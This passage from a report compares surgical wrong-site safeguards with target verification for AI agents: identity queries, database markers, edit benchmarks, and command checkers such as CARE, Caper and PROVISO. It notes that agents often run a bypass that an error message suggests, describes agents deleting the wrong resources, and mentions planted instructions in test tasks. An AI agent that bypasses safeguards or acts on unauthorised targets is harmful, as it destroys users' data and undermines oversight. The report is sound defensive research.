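The longest series comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Neily and colleagues found that the rate of the most harmful reported errors in its operating rooms fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 procedures between 2000 and 2017, a statistically significant trend across about 6.6 million procedures. At the VHA's volume of roughly 400,000 operations a year, that is a decline from about seven such errors a year to two.

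Neily and colleagues think it unlikely that reported errors fell because staff had stopped reporting them. Their reason is that reports of close calls, where someone noticed the mistake before any incision or injection, showed no clear trend over the same period.

The rate of reported errors of any severity rose from 0.4 per 10,000 in 2006–2009 to 0.53 in 2010–2017. The researchers attribute the rise to a notification system, introduced in 2010, that made it clear which events staff had to report. One of those events was implanting a lens after its expiry date, which accounts for 52 of the 277 errors. The Joint Commission doesn't count this as wrong-site surgery. A new reporting rule can therefore raise the total without any change in what surgeons do. Severe errors are probably harder to overlook, but each hospital assigns its own harm scores and may apply the scale differently.

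Even if the decline in harmful errors is real, the series can't show that the protocol caused it. The statistical model fits one trend through all the years and does not test for a change in 2004. The VHA was also taking other measures, including quarterly reviews of errors with surgical leaders and stricter rules on X-rays in spinal surgery.

Investigators listed 507 root causes for the 277 errors. The largest group, at 28.4%, was time-outs that the team had done incorrectly or incompletely. This is a share of causes, so better time-outs would not necessarily have prevented 28.4% of the errors. The share may also be high because the time-out is the last check before the incision, so an investigator can fault it for nearly any mistake that began earlier. Neily and colleagues see the figure as a possible sign of progress. In their previous report the top cause was a lack of standard procedures,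 whereas investigators now sometimes note that a team did the time-out but not mindfully.

### Recent reports and malpractice payments

Two newer sources seem to conflict on whether the problem is growing. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), the latest edition available, lists 127 reports of wrong surgery for 2024, up from 112 in 2023 and 89 in 2022. But malpractice payments for similar errors have fallen for two decades.

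Of the 127 reports, 86 involved the wrong site, and 48 of those were on the wrong side of the body. A third of the wrong-side cases were nerve blocks or injections for pain. None of the errors killed a patient, but 36% caused severe and permanent harm.

These reports can't give an incidence because hospitals choose whether to send them, and nobody counts the operations at risk. The Joint Commission warns against inferring frequencies or trends from them. Total reports of serious events rose by 12% in 2024, close to the 13% rise for wrong surgery, so hospitals may have reported more. The count is also far too low to be complete. It is about a quarter of Hempel's estimate of 500 a year, which is one of the lower estimates. Texas hospitals alone report at least 200 surgical "never events" a year, including objects left inside patients, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals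 hundreds of Texans have suffered from potentially deadly surgical* (2026). The Joint Commission's national total for wrong surgery and retained objects was only 246, although the categories may not match exactly.

Future counts may be hard to compare with these. Jacobs (2026) explains that the Joint Commission changed its framework for serious events in January 2026 to match a national list. Minnesota has changed its reporting year, so the latest Minnesota Department of Health report covers about 15 months instead of 12.

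*National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) draws on a federal database of malpractice payments made on behalf of individual practitioners. It covers physicians' payments for a retained object, the wrong body part, the wrong patient, or the wrong procedure or treatment. From 2004 to 2025, reports of these payments fell by an average of 4.1% a year. Reports for the wrong body part, the closest match to wrong-site surgery, fell by 3.6% a year, enough to more than halve the count over the period.

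Malpractice payments in general also fell. To allow for this, Bettis and colleagues calculated the four categories' share of all physician payment reports. That share fell from 3.98% to 3.05%, so reports in those categories declined somewhat faster than the rest.

Payments are a poor measure of how often surgeons make these errors. Many injured patients never claim, and some claims close without payment. One error can also produce several reports if more than one doctor pays. The median delay between the error and the report is three years.

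Changes in physicians' employment could also reduce the number of recorded payments with no change in safety. The database records a payment only if it names an individual practitioner, so a claim that a hospital settles in its own name does not appear. In 2012, 60.1% of American physicians worked in private practice, but by 2024 only 42.2% did, so hospitals may now settle more of these claims themselves. The public data don't record who employed the doctor, and Bettis and colleagues could not test this explanation.

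### Why a direct test would need millions of operations

A large randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but the rarity of the error makes one impractical. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a new check halves the rate of wrong-site surgery. They give the check to one group of patients and compare them with an equal group who don't have it. A standard formula gives the number of operations, *n*, needed in each group:

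*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the error rate without the check and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The value of *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of *z*₂ sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

Hempel's median of 0.09 per 10,000 gives *p*₁ = 0.000009, and half of that is *p*₂ = 0.0000045. Then:

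1. (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is about 7.85.
2. The sum in square brackets is about 0.0000135.
3. The squared difference between the rates is about 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹.
4. So *n* is about 5.2 million operations in each group, or more than 10 million in total.

Even in a trial this size, researchers would expect only about 47 errors in one group and 24 in the other. All the VHA's operating rooms together would take about 26 years to supply enough patients. The trial would actually need more patients than this, because it would have to assign whole hospitals to one group or the other, and patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

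The required size depends heavily on the starting rate. The table shows how many cases each group needs if the check halves the rate.

| Error | Rate without the check | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-site surgery, Hempel's median | 0.09 per 10,000 | 5.2 million |
| Wrong-site surgery, VHA rate for 2010–2017 | 0.53 per 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Wrong-site surgery, highest published rate | 4.5 per 10,000 | 105,000 |
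| Agents' wrong-target errors with a uniquely named target | 9.6% of runs with an action | 450 |

The last row uses the result from Ji and colleagues' benchmark. Developers can run an agent thousands of times in a test system full of hazards, which nobody can do with patients. Checks for agents are therefore much easier to evaluate than the surgical protocol, at least under test conditions. In practice, a benchmark would need more than 450 runs because runs of similar tasks aren't independent, but developers could still easily run enough.

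Because wrong-site surgery is rare, researchers have mostly had to measure other things, such as near misses, completed checklists or planted mistakes. These measures show whether a check works as intended, but not how many wrong-site operations it prevents.

### A system that withholds the scalpel blade

A *forcing function* is a design that makes the next step impossible until an earlier one is complete. A microwave oven that won't start with its door open is a familiar example. Safety specialists tend to rank forcing functions above training and checklists because they don't rely on anyone remembering a rule. Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues (2020), in *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses*, report on a commercial version for surgery called StartBox. It works like the Pennsylvania hospital's rule about leaving the blade off the scalpel, with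 an electronic record added:

1. In the clinic, the surgeon records a spoken description of the planned operation, including the side, in the patient's presence.
2. When the patient arrives for surgery, staff check the booking against this record. They scan the patient's wristband and link it to a sealed kit of blades, which is lavender for left, rose for right and grey if there is no side.
3. Staff play the recording before the patient enters the operating room and again just before the time-out.
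4. Anyone who notices a discrepancy can register a "No Go", which the team must resolve before starting.
5. The surgeon receives the first blade only after the team has completed and recorded the time-out.

Eleven surgeons at six sites used the system for 487 orthopaedic operations, of which 336 were on the spine. None was a wrong-site operation, and staff recorded 17 near misses (3%). Six involved the patient's details, such as a wrong date of birth, five the side, four the description of the procedure and two the site. In one, the surgeon had planned to replace a right knee, but someone booked the left knee and the patient signed a consent form for it. The team postponed the operation and later confirmed that the right knee was correct. In another, a patient heard the recording and realised that the consent form described a different spinal operation.

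The absence of wrong-site errors in the 487 operations that used StartBox is weak evidence that it prevents them. At Hempel's rate, that many operations would produce 0.004 errors on average, and even at the highest published rate they would produce only 0.2, so zero was by far the most likely result with or without StartBox. The data are also compatible with a true error rate as high as 0.6%, which is far higher than any published estimate for ordinary surgery.

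The near misses are more informative, but they mainly support the comparison of records. Preoperative nurses registered nine of them and clinic schedulers three, all well before the surgeon needed the blade. Circulating nurses in the operating room registered four, and a surgeon registered one. The paper describes no case in which the missing blade stopped a team that tried to start. It also has no comparison group, and Gloystein and colleagues accept that standard checks might have caught the same discrepancies, probably without anyone recording them. Three of the five researchers hold shares in the company that makes StartBox, and a fourth consults for it.

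### The WHO checklist, deaths and complications

The evidence for the WHO checklist is stronger, but it concerns different outcomes. The Cochrane review summarises an international study from 2007–2008 in which hospitals introduced the 19-item version. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications in hospital fell from 11% to 7%. These outcomes are common enough that, by the formula above, a trial would need only about 3,600 patients in each group to detect that drop in deaths.

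A drop in wrong-site operations could explain almost none of this improvement. Deaths fell by 70 per 10,000 patients, while the highest published rate of wrong-site surgery is 4.5 per 10,000, and few of those errors are fatal. If the checklist saved these lives, it did so in other ways, perhaps through its items on antibiotics and expected blood loss or through better communication. Stahel and colleagues' complaint that such items distract from the check of patient and site could still be right, because a longer list could reduce deaths overall while making that check less careful.

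The international study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other improvements over the period could have contributed. A later study of a different, broader checklist partly addressed this by including control hospitals. Complications fell significantly at the six hospitals that introduced the checklist and did not change at the five controls. A third study, of more than 25,000 patients, found fewer deaths after hospitals adopted a checklist, and the benefit was strongly related to how fully staff completed it. That relationship is harder to interpret because staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

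In 2014, Treadwell and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of hospitals that had introduced the WHO checklist or the Universal Protocol. The review linked the WHO checklist to fewer deaths and complications but found no research on whether either one prevents wrong-site surgery.

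## Labels and identifiers that let an agent recognise its target

A surgeon marks the knee to be operated on, so the information stays with the knee even if staff mislay a consent form or mix up two scans. A database, cloud account or cluster can carry a similar mark, which an agent can usually read with one short command.

### Evidence from the agent's side and from the target

An agent about to delete the database "orders" may believe it is connected to staging because the user's prompt mentions staging, the connection settings are in a file called `staging.env`, and the server address is in a variable called `STAGING_DB_HOST`. All of this evidence comes from the agent's side of the connection, and it would not change if somebody pasted the production address into that file.

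An agent can query the target for identifying information, such as a database server's address or a cloud provider's account number. The response comes from the system the agent has reached, so a wrong connection usually produces a different response, regardless of the settings file's name.

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, keeps a small table in each database that records the database's environment. Some of its developers disliked the clutter, and one suggested an alternative in a forum thread, *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*. Rails would compare the current connection settings with the production settings on file and ask for confirmation if they matched. A reply, apparently from Richard Schneeman, who had come up with the table, gave two cases that he thought this check would miss. Developers sometimes copy the production settings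 into the development section to debug a problem with live data. Others supply the production address through a variable and never write it in the settings file, so Rails has nothing to compare. He wanted developers to be safer "even when you're not being careful", and Rails kept the table.

The agent still needs separate evidence of which target the user intended, because the target's own labels can't show this. An account number is useful only if the agent knows which number to expect. Somebody has to record the expected value beforehand, from a source other than the query. If an agent runs the query, records the result as "the staging account" and later checks against that record, the two will match even if the account is the wrong one. A surgical consent form filled in from the operating schedule has the same weakness, because it repeats any error in the schedule.

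### Four identity queries

| Target | Query | What the answer establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS account | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | The account and user behind the credentials | The region, the resource and who owns it |
| Kubernetes cluster | `kubectl get namespace kube-system -o jsonpath='{.metadata.uid}'` | Which cluster answered | Which part of the cluster a command will affect |
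| PostgreSQL database | `SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), inet_server_port();` | The database name and the address that accepted the connection | Whether the data is live or a copy |
| File or folder (Linux) | `realpath -e ./build` | Where the path leads after following links | Which machine this is, and any links inside the folder |

The sample output in *get-caller-identity*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, consists of a user ID, a 12-digit account number and the user's full identifier. The command needs no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly denied it, so an agent with very limited access can still run it. AWS shows elsewhere that adding `--query Account --output text` reduces the output to the account number, which is easy to compare.

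The account number identifies the caller, though, and the caller may not own the target. If another account has shared a storage area with the caller, the query returns the caller's account, not the owner's. The query also can't distinguish staging from production if the company keeps both in one account.

Kubernetes has no official cluster ID, so OpenTelemetry's *K8s*, part of a standard for describing monitoring data, recommends using the ID of the `kube-system` namespace. Every cluster has this namespace, a partition that Kubernetes uses for its own programs, and its system-generated ID lasts until somebody rebuilds the cluster. After a rebuild, a check against the recorded ID would block legitimate work, but that is safer than letting an agent act on the wrong cluster. The command `kubectl config current-context` prints only a label from the local settings, and a context labelled "staging"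 could contain the address of the production cluster.

*System Information Functions and Operators* documents the PostgreSQL functions. The address functions return an empty value if the connection runs through a Unix socket, a channel within one machine, so a check should treat an empty value as a failure. Private addresses can also repeat across separate networks, so staging and production may each have a server at 10.0.0.5.

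`SELECT system_identifier FROM pg_control_system();` returns another, longer PostgreSQL identifier, which covers the whole server rather than a single database. Packt's *Locating the database's system identifier* explains that this identifier stays the same when someone backs up or clones the server. PostgreSQL recommends using it to check that a standby's starting copy came from the right server. GitLab's live server and its standby would therefore have shared an identifier, and only the address or host name could have told them apart. A staging server built from a physical copy of production also shares production's identifier.

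The file query would not have helped GitLab either, because the data folder had the same path on both machines. An agent working over a remote connection needs the machine's name as well as the path.

An identity query also doesn't verify the target of a command that uses a different connection. An agent might query the staging database through one connection and then run `dropdb orders` in a terminal where PGHOST contains the production address. The query and the command need to use the same credentials and settings, and preferably the same session.

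### Markers stored inside the target

An address or ID can distinguish two systems, but it doesn't indicate what either is for. A *marker* is a record of the target's purpose, stored inside the target. When a developer updates a database's structure, Ruby on Rails writes a marker to it as a row with the key "environment" and a value such as "staging". Before certain destructive tasks, Rails reads the marker and stops if the stored environment is on a protected list or differs from the current session's environment. By default, the list contains only production.

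A marker is ordinary data, so a full copy of the database includes it. Hartherz (2017), in *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"*, describes a case where a developer loads a copy of the staging database onto a development machine and then tries to delete it. Rails blocks the deletion because the copy's marker is still set to "staging". The developer can fix this false alarm with one command.

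Copying in the other direction is more dangerous. A new production database built from a copy of staging has the marker "staging", and until somebody corrects it, an agent in a staging session could pass both checks and delete the database. The marker could also be wrong without any copying, because Rails takes the value from the session that runs the update. A developer who updates production from a session set to "development" would presumably label it "development".

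The error message creates another problem because it includes the command that changes the marker to match the current session. That command is the right fix for a developer who has just loaded a copy, but an agent connected to the wrong database would see the same message, and running the command would overwrite the evidence of its mistake. Madden warns that agents often use a bypass when an error message mentions one. A separate variable switches off the Rails check altogether.

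The check also applies only to Rails' own command-line tasks. According to The Ruby Toolbox's *rails_db_guard*, which describes an add-on, Rails does nothing to stop destructive actions run from the application or its console. The add-on therefore blocks the connection itself if the session and the protected database don't match. Neither safeguard would stop `dropdb orders`, because PostgreSQL treats a table that Rails created like any other table.

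Version 8 of Prisma, the tool involved in the Supabase incident, uses a different marker. Prisma computes a *hash*, a short code derived from the planned structure of the database, and stores in the database the hash it currently matches. Madden claims that this marker stops a migration if the settings file or connection string is wrong. Prisma's *Core concepts* describes a narrower protection, in which the migration command stops if the stored hash appears nowhere in the project's migration history. This would catch an agent that connects to another project's database. But the same structure always produces the same hash, so staging and production have identical markers whenever they are on the same version. If production is one version behind, its hash is still in the history, and the command applies the missing migration. An agent therefore needs another way to identify which environment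 it is connected to.

### Names that come back and identifiers that don't

Names are readable, but a new object can reuse an old name, and in Kubernetes two objects of different types can both be named `myapp-1234` at the same time. Kubernetes also gives each object a system-generated ID that is never reused during the life of the cluster. OpenTelemetry quotes the standard for these IDs, under which any two generated before the year 3603 are certain, or at least extremely likely, to differ.

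An agent that recorded the ID of the object it inspected can detect that someone has since replaced it. The ID doesn't help if the agent chose the wrong object, as happened at PocketOS. It makes sense to record both the object's name and its ID, since the name helps a person or a model judge whether this is the right object, and the ID specifies which object they judged.

Even a permanent identifier is unique only within some scope. PostgreSQL numbers its internal objects, but it discourages looking up an object's comment by number alone, because objects in different internal catalogues can have the same number and the lookup might return the wrong comment. A complete identifier includes the object's type and the system it belongs to. Such identifiers could have exposed the mix-up of apps and sites at Atlassian.

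An identifier can also belong to a record about an object instead of the object itself. Kubernetes keeps a record for each machine in a cluster. If someone rebuilds a machine under its old name but leaves the record in place, the record keeps the same ID and Kubernetes treats the new machine as the old one.

### Defaults

When a command omits part of its target, the software fills it in, as with PostgreSQL's default server or the current Kubernetes context, which selects the cluster, namespace and user. Nobody reviewing the command can see the result of that choice. Other defaults are just as easy to miss:

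- PostgreSQL groups tables into *schemas* and searches them in a set order. `DROP TABLE orders` removes the first table called "orders" that it finds in that order, although a later schema may contain another.
- In Kubernetes, a relative path inside a settings file starts from that file's location, while the same path typed in a command starts from the current folder.
- Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, puts each new connection in database 0 unless the client selects another.

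The agent can name the target in the command, as in `kubectl --context staging -n payments delete pod worker-3`. A reviewer can then see which environment the agent meant, and switching the current context in another terminal window doesn't change the command's target. But "staging" is still a label on the agent's side, so the query that checks the target's identity needs to use the same options.

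A team can also remove the default by leaving the current context empty, which Kubernetes allows. Its rules call for an error if no other setting supplies a server address, so an agent that forgets to specify the context gets an error message instead of failing silently. The drawback is that people have to type more.

### Symbolic links

A *symbolic link* is a file that contains the path of another file or folder. Most programs that open the link get the file or folder at that path. For example, a web server might have a link called `current` to the folder with the latest release, so that engineers can switch releases by changing the link.

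A small difference in a command can determine whether it affects a link or the folder it points to. On Linux, `rm -r current` removes only the link, but `rm -r current/*` deletes the files in the release folder, because the path to each file goes through the link.

The command `realpath` follows every symbolic link in a path and prints the final location. With the option `-e`, it fails if the path doesn't exist. Without that option, it accepts a path whose last part doesn't exist, so a mistyped name can produce a plausible path. `pwd` can also mislead, because in most shells it prints the path the user took to the current folder, including any links. `pwd -P` prints the folder's real location.

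A folder can contain links to other places, as in the Windows junction incident, so resolving only the top folder's path is not enough before a recursive deletion. A careful script removes each link without following it. `realpath` also doesn't reveal *mounts*, where an administrator has attached another disk or a network folder at an ordinary-looking path. Running `df` on the path shows which disk or server holds the files.

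### Edits that land in the wrong place

When an agent edits a file, its target is the lines that should change. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how reliably different methods locate those lines when the file has changed since the agent read it.

The test used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi fixed the correct result of each edit in advance, so a program could identify with certainty any edit made in the wrong place. Althoubi then presented the same edit in several formats and made small changes to the file, such as new indentation or extra lines above the target. Each of the 23,040 trials ended in the correct result, a refusal that the agent could see and respond to, or a silent failure.

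| How the edit locates its target | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest similar text | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff, with surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7%, in unchanged files |

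Line numbers worked perfectly until the file changed. After a shift of a single line, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 applied to the wrong range, and the edit corrupted 99.1% of files without an error. Function names failed even in unchanged files, because a file can contain two functions with the same name, and the edit replaced the wrong one in 12.7% of cases.

Quoting the old text works better because only the right place in the file should match it. If the text has changed, the program finds no match and rejects the edit. This strictness also explains the low success rates for exact quotation, since new indentation alone prevents a match. After a rejection, the agent can read the file again and retry, which takes an extra step.

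The zeros in the table also depend on refusing the edit if the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the program take the first match instead, silent errors rose to 2.0% for exact quotation and 2.3% for quotation that ignored spacing. The silent error rate for matching by similarity rose from 2.3% to 39.3% for edits with several parts, because each part quoted less text.

Althoubi combined these lessons in a tool called Robust-Apply:

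1. It refuses the edit if the quoted text is too short.
2. It looks for an exact match, then for one that ignores spacing, and applies the edit if there is only one.
3. Otherwise it finds the most similar passages. It accepts the best only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the runner-up by at least 0.20.
4. If no passage qualifies, it refuses.

In 8,320 trials, Robust-Apply made one silent error, which occurred when a standard program for applying diffs put a block in a shifted position because its settings allowed an imperfect match. Because Robust-Apply is so cautious, it completed only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for plain similarity matching.

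These percentages describe what happens after a file has changed and don't measure how often files change in real work. Althoubi checked only nine edits and 42 commands from an actual model, and all of them were valid. A repeat with 55 edits to another Python project gave similar results, but other languages might not.

Quoted text also identifies only a place within a file. If staging and production have separate copies of the same settings file, the quoted text appears in both, and the edit will succeed in whichever copy the agent has opened.

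### A valid command is not a verified target

In the paper's other experiment, the verifier checked shell commands before they ran. It tested whether the syntax was correct, whether the program existed on the machine and whether the program's documentation listed the options used. Out of 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks of syntax and program names caught half the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from an option that the program accepted but that the verifier had failed to find in the program's help text. When the verifier stopped checking one ambiguous style of option, false alarms fell to 7.0%. It still caught as many errors, because none of the test's invalid commands used that style.

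The verifier checks only whether a command can run. `dropdb orders` has correct syntax, names an installed program and uses no unknown options, so it would pass in both a staging session and a production session. Althoubi acknowledges that the verifier has no access to the model's intent and doesn't check whether the change is right. The suggested extensions, such as confirming that a file exists before changing it, have the same limit, because the production file exists too.

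Althoubi argues that designers should discourage identifiers that include nothing a program could compare with the target, a principle that is useful for larger targets. The volume number at PocketOS was such an identifier. If the hosting company's deletion request had also required the environment's name, the server could have checked that name against its own records and refused the request if they didn't match.

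### Which marking rules carry over

An agent can identify its target more reliably from a marker within the target, such as one stored in the database, than from a label kept separately. Surgeons likewise mark the skin and not the dressing. The name of a settings file, the label of a Kubernetes context and the title of a terminal window are all separate from the target. A Terraform state file is also separate from the resources it lists, which is how a stale one could redirect the deletion at DataTalks.Club.

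Old marks need to be removed or corrected, whether they are ink from an earlier surgery or the marker in a restored database. The team that restores a copy should correct its marker before anyone else connects, ideally in the restore script.

A label or identifier also has to distinguish the target from its neighbours. An agent can delete the wrong database in the correct account, just as a surgeon can operate on the wrong finger of the correct hand. An account number is enough only if everything in the account is disposable. Kubernetes lets users label individual objects, which is more precise, but several objects can share a label. A command that deletes everything labelled "old" will also delete any objects that somebody gave that label for another reason.

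The rule against writing "no" on the other side applies less well to software, because a program compares the text exactly. Unmarked objects are a bigger problem for software. Rails protects databases marked "production", but a database that Rails has never migrated has no marker, so Rails skips the comparison. It would be safer to allow deletion only when a marker identifies the database as disposable, much as the German clinic kept unmarked patients out of the operating room.

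A surgeon draws a new mark for each operation, with the patient's agreement. An environment marker stays in place for years and serves every task, so it is more like the patient's wristband. It can show that the agent is in staging, but not which of three old branches the user wants to delete. The user could label the chosen branch for that one job. The agent shouldn't be able to write this label itself, or it could mark whatever it had already decided to delete.

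Some targets can't be marked. An outside service may not support labels, and an empty disk has nowhere to store a marker. An agent can then inspect the contents directly, as surgeons use imaging where ink doesn't work, such as on teeth.

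## Automatic checks of what a command will change

An identity query prevents a mistake only if something acts on the answer. A program can do this after the agent proposes a command and before the harness runs it. The program works out which objects the command would affect, compares them with those the task authorised, and then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines the comparison precisely. Each task has a set of targets that the agent may modify. An action counts as authorised if every target it explicitly specifies belongs to that set, and as out of scope otherwise. Two rates then describe a checker's mistakes:

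- The *miss rate* is the share of out-of-scope actions that it approves.
- The *false-block rate* is the share of authorised actions that it blocks.

A checker can bring either rate to zero by blocking everything or approving everything, so neither means much without the other.

The definition covers only explicit targets, but `dropdb orders` names a database without naming a server. A checker has to work out the server before it can compare the target with the authorisation. It should ask the user if it can't identify the server, or if the authorisation fits several objects, as "the old branch" does in a repository with three old branches.

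### Two independent inputs

Take the earlier case of an agent that has to delete the staging database "orders" but finds the production address in `staging.env`. Its plan gives the target as "orders" on prod-db.example, which it believes is the staging server. Here are three ways to build the check:

| Source of the authorised target | Source of the actual target | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
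| The agent's plan | A query to the server | prod-db = prod-db | Allowed |
| The company's list of staging servers | The name of the settings file | staging = staging | Allowed |
| The company's list of staging servers | A query to the server | staging-db ≠ prod-db | Refused |

The first check queries the real server but compares the answer with a plan that contains the same wrong address. The second has the correct list but relies on the agent's label to determine where the command will go. Only the third finds the error, because it uses two inputs that don't depend on the agent's belief.

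If the agent can edit the list of staging servers, the third check becomes equivalent to the first. If the list is out of date, the check will block legitimate work or approve a server that has since gone live.

### Dry runs and plans

The simplest way to find out what a command will change is to run it in a mode that reports the changes without making them. In Terraform, `terraform plan` reads the current condition of the resources in the state file, compares them with the configuration, and lists every resource Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform plan -destroy` lists what `terraform destroy` would remove. An ordinary plan also shows when a small edit would force Terraform to delete a resource and build a new one, which is hard to predict from the edit itself.

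A Terraform plan covers only the resources Terraform manages. It lists a database as one item, whether the database is empty or holds two million rows. It doesn't separately list automated backups that are deleted with the database or outside programs that depend on it.

Kubernetes offers two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, the command-line tool mostly prints the object it would send. With `--dry-run=server`, it sends the request to the cluster, which runs its usual permission and validity checks but doesn't store the result. The server version is the better test because it uses the cluster's rules and data, but it doesn't show what other parts of Kubernetes would do afterwards. For example, a dry run of a namespace deletion lists only the namespace, although the real deletion would also remove everything inside it.

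Both tools perform the dry run against whichever system the real command would reach. If the current Kubernetes context points to production, the dry run succeeds in production, and its output may look exactly like the output from staging. The harness therefore needs to query the system's identity through the same connection and attach the result to the dry run.

Some commands provide no way to test their effects before making them permanent. For example, PostgreSQL can delete a table inside a transaction and then roll back the transaction, but it does not allow deleting a whole database inside a transaction, and `dropdb` has no dry-run option.

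A dry run lists what a command would change but leaves a person or program to judge the list, so it has no miss rate of its own. A program can judge the list by matching each item against the authorised set. The target can also change between the dry run and the real run, which the next section covers.

### Rules for dangerous commands

Many existing checks don't look up the target at all. They search the command for signs of danger, such as a recursive deletion or a write to a system folder. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a detailed filter of this kind for single shell commands. It works in three stages:

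1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and decoding disguised text.
2. It scores four kinds of evidence from 0 to 1: the type of operation, the sensitivity of the file paths, matches with 139 known risky patterns, and suspicious structure. The first three each contribute 30% of the total score and the last contributes 10%.
3. It allows commands that score below 0.15 and refuses those at 0.35 or above. Between the two, it refuses if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise passes the command to a language model.

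The main test had 220 dangerous commands, most of them from public collections of simulated attacks, and 329 safe ones. CARE missed 24.1% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. It took 2.3 milliseconds per command on average, because only 23 of the 549 commands went to the language model. Without the model, it took 0.34 milliseconds, missed the same share of dangerous commands and blocked 1.8% of the safe ones.

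On less familiar collections, the false-block rate rose to between 8 and 13%. Even without that rise, more than half of CARE's blocks can be false alarms when few commands are dangerous. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76 of the dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless commands.

These figures don't measure wrong-target errors. The test labels each command as dangerous or safe regardless of what anyone asked for, and CARE never receives the user's request. It does receive the working folder's location and can follow symbolic links, so it could detect that a harmless-looking path leads to a system folder. But it doesn't receive the value of PGHOST, so `dropdb orders` would get the same score in a staging session as in a production session.

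The same problem affects any filter that reads only the command. For example, a filter would probably allow `systemctl restart payments`, which restarts a service, because the command deletes nothing, touches no sensitive path and matches no attack pattern. But if the agent is connected to production in the middle of the day, the restart may interrupt customers' payments. The danger comes from the agent reaching a different server from the one the user meant, and the command doesn't identify either server.

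A stricter filter doesn't help, because it would also block the restart in staging. A text-only filter is always wrong about one of the two identical commands in such a pair. Althoubi's check of whether a command is valid has the same limitation.

### Running the command on a copy

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, whose effect depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. In one project, `clean` deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the version history.

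The Caper system extends dry runs to commands that don't have them. It saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command for real inside the container and records what happens. A language model then reads the user's task, the session so far, the command and a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

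To test this, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which a project tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each had a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code was harmless. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Some agents either never ran the harmful command or recovered from it, so only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval.

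Three checkers had trouble distinguishing dangerous commands from their safe twins. One text-based guard blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and the same share of the safe ones. Caper's own approval model, without the report of effects, blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. CARE blocked few commands of either kind, and 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, barely fewer than with no check.

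When the model read the command and related files and wrote down the effects it expected, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues think this is because the model remains uncertain after making a prediction, while observing the actual effects can confirm that a command is safe.

They also compared Caper with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo mistakes. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent evidently overlooked or accepted many changes that a separate reviewer would have rejected.

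The planted harm in these tasks is closer to an over-scope error than a wrong-target error, since the tool does its job and also damages something else. In a second benchmark, with 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. Those tasks include agents' own mistakes as well as planted instructions and unsafe requests, and the results don't report wrong-target errors separately.

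Caper can restore only what is inside the container, so the researchers switch off its network access. If the agent ran `dropdb orders` there, the command couldn't reach a remote server. The report would list the attempted connection and its destination, which might reveal the production address, but it couldn't show what the command would have deleted. Commands that act on databases and cloud accounts therefore still require a lookup of the target.

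### Task contracts

A *task contract* records what the agent may do and to which objects. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one with four parts: the objective, the permitted operations, the authorised resources or recipients, and the condition for finishing. The contract comes from the user and whoever set up the agent. Everything the agent reads while working, such as documents and tool output, counts as external.

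Under their rule, the contract must authorise the operation and the target, but other details may come from external material. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the agent may take the amount from the invoice, but a line in the invoice asking for payment to account C can't authorise a new recipient. In the earlier example, the rule would stop an address in `staging.env` from authorising the production server as a target.

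PROVISO is a small neural network. Rather than applying the rule directly, it learns from labelled examples whether to commit an action or choose an alternative, such as refusing. In a test of 707 tool calls, it missed 1 of 340 unsafe calls (0.3%) and blocked 5 of 367 safe ones (1.4%). The labels cover unsafe calls in general, so these results don't give a rate for wrong targets.

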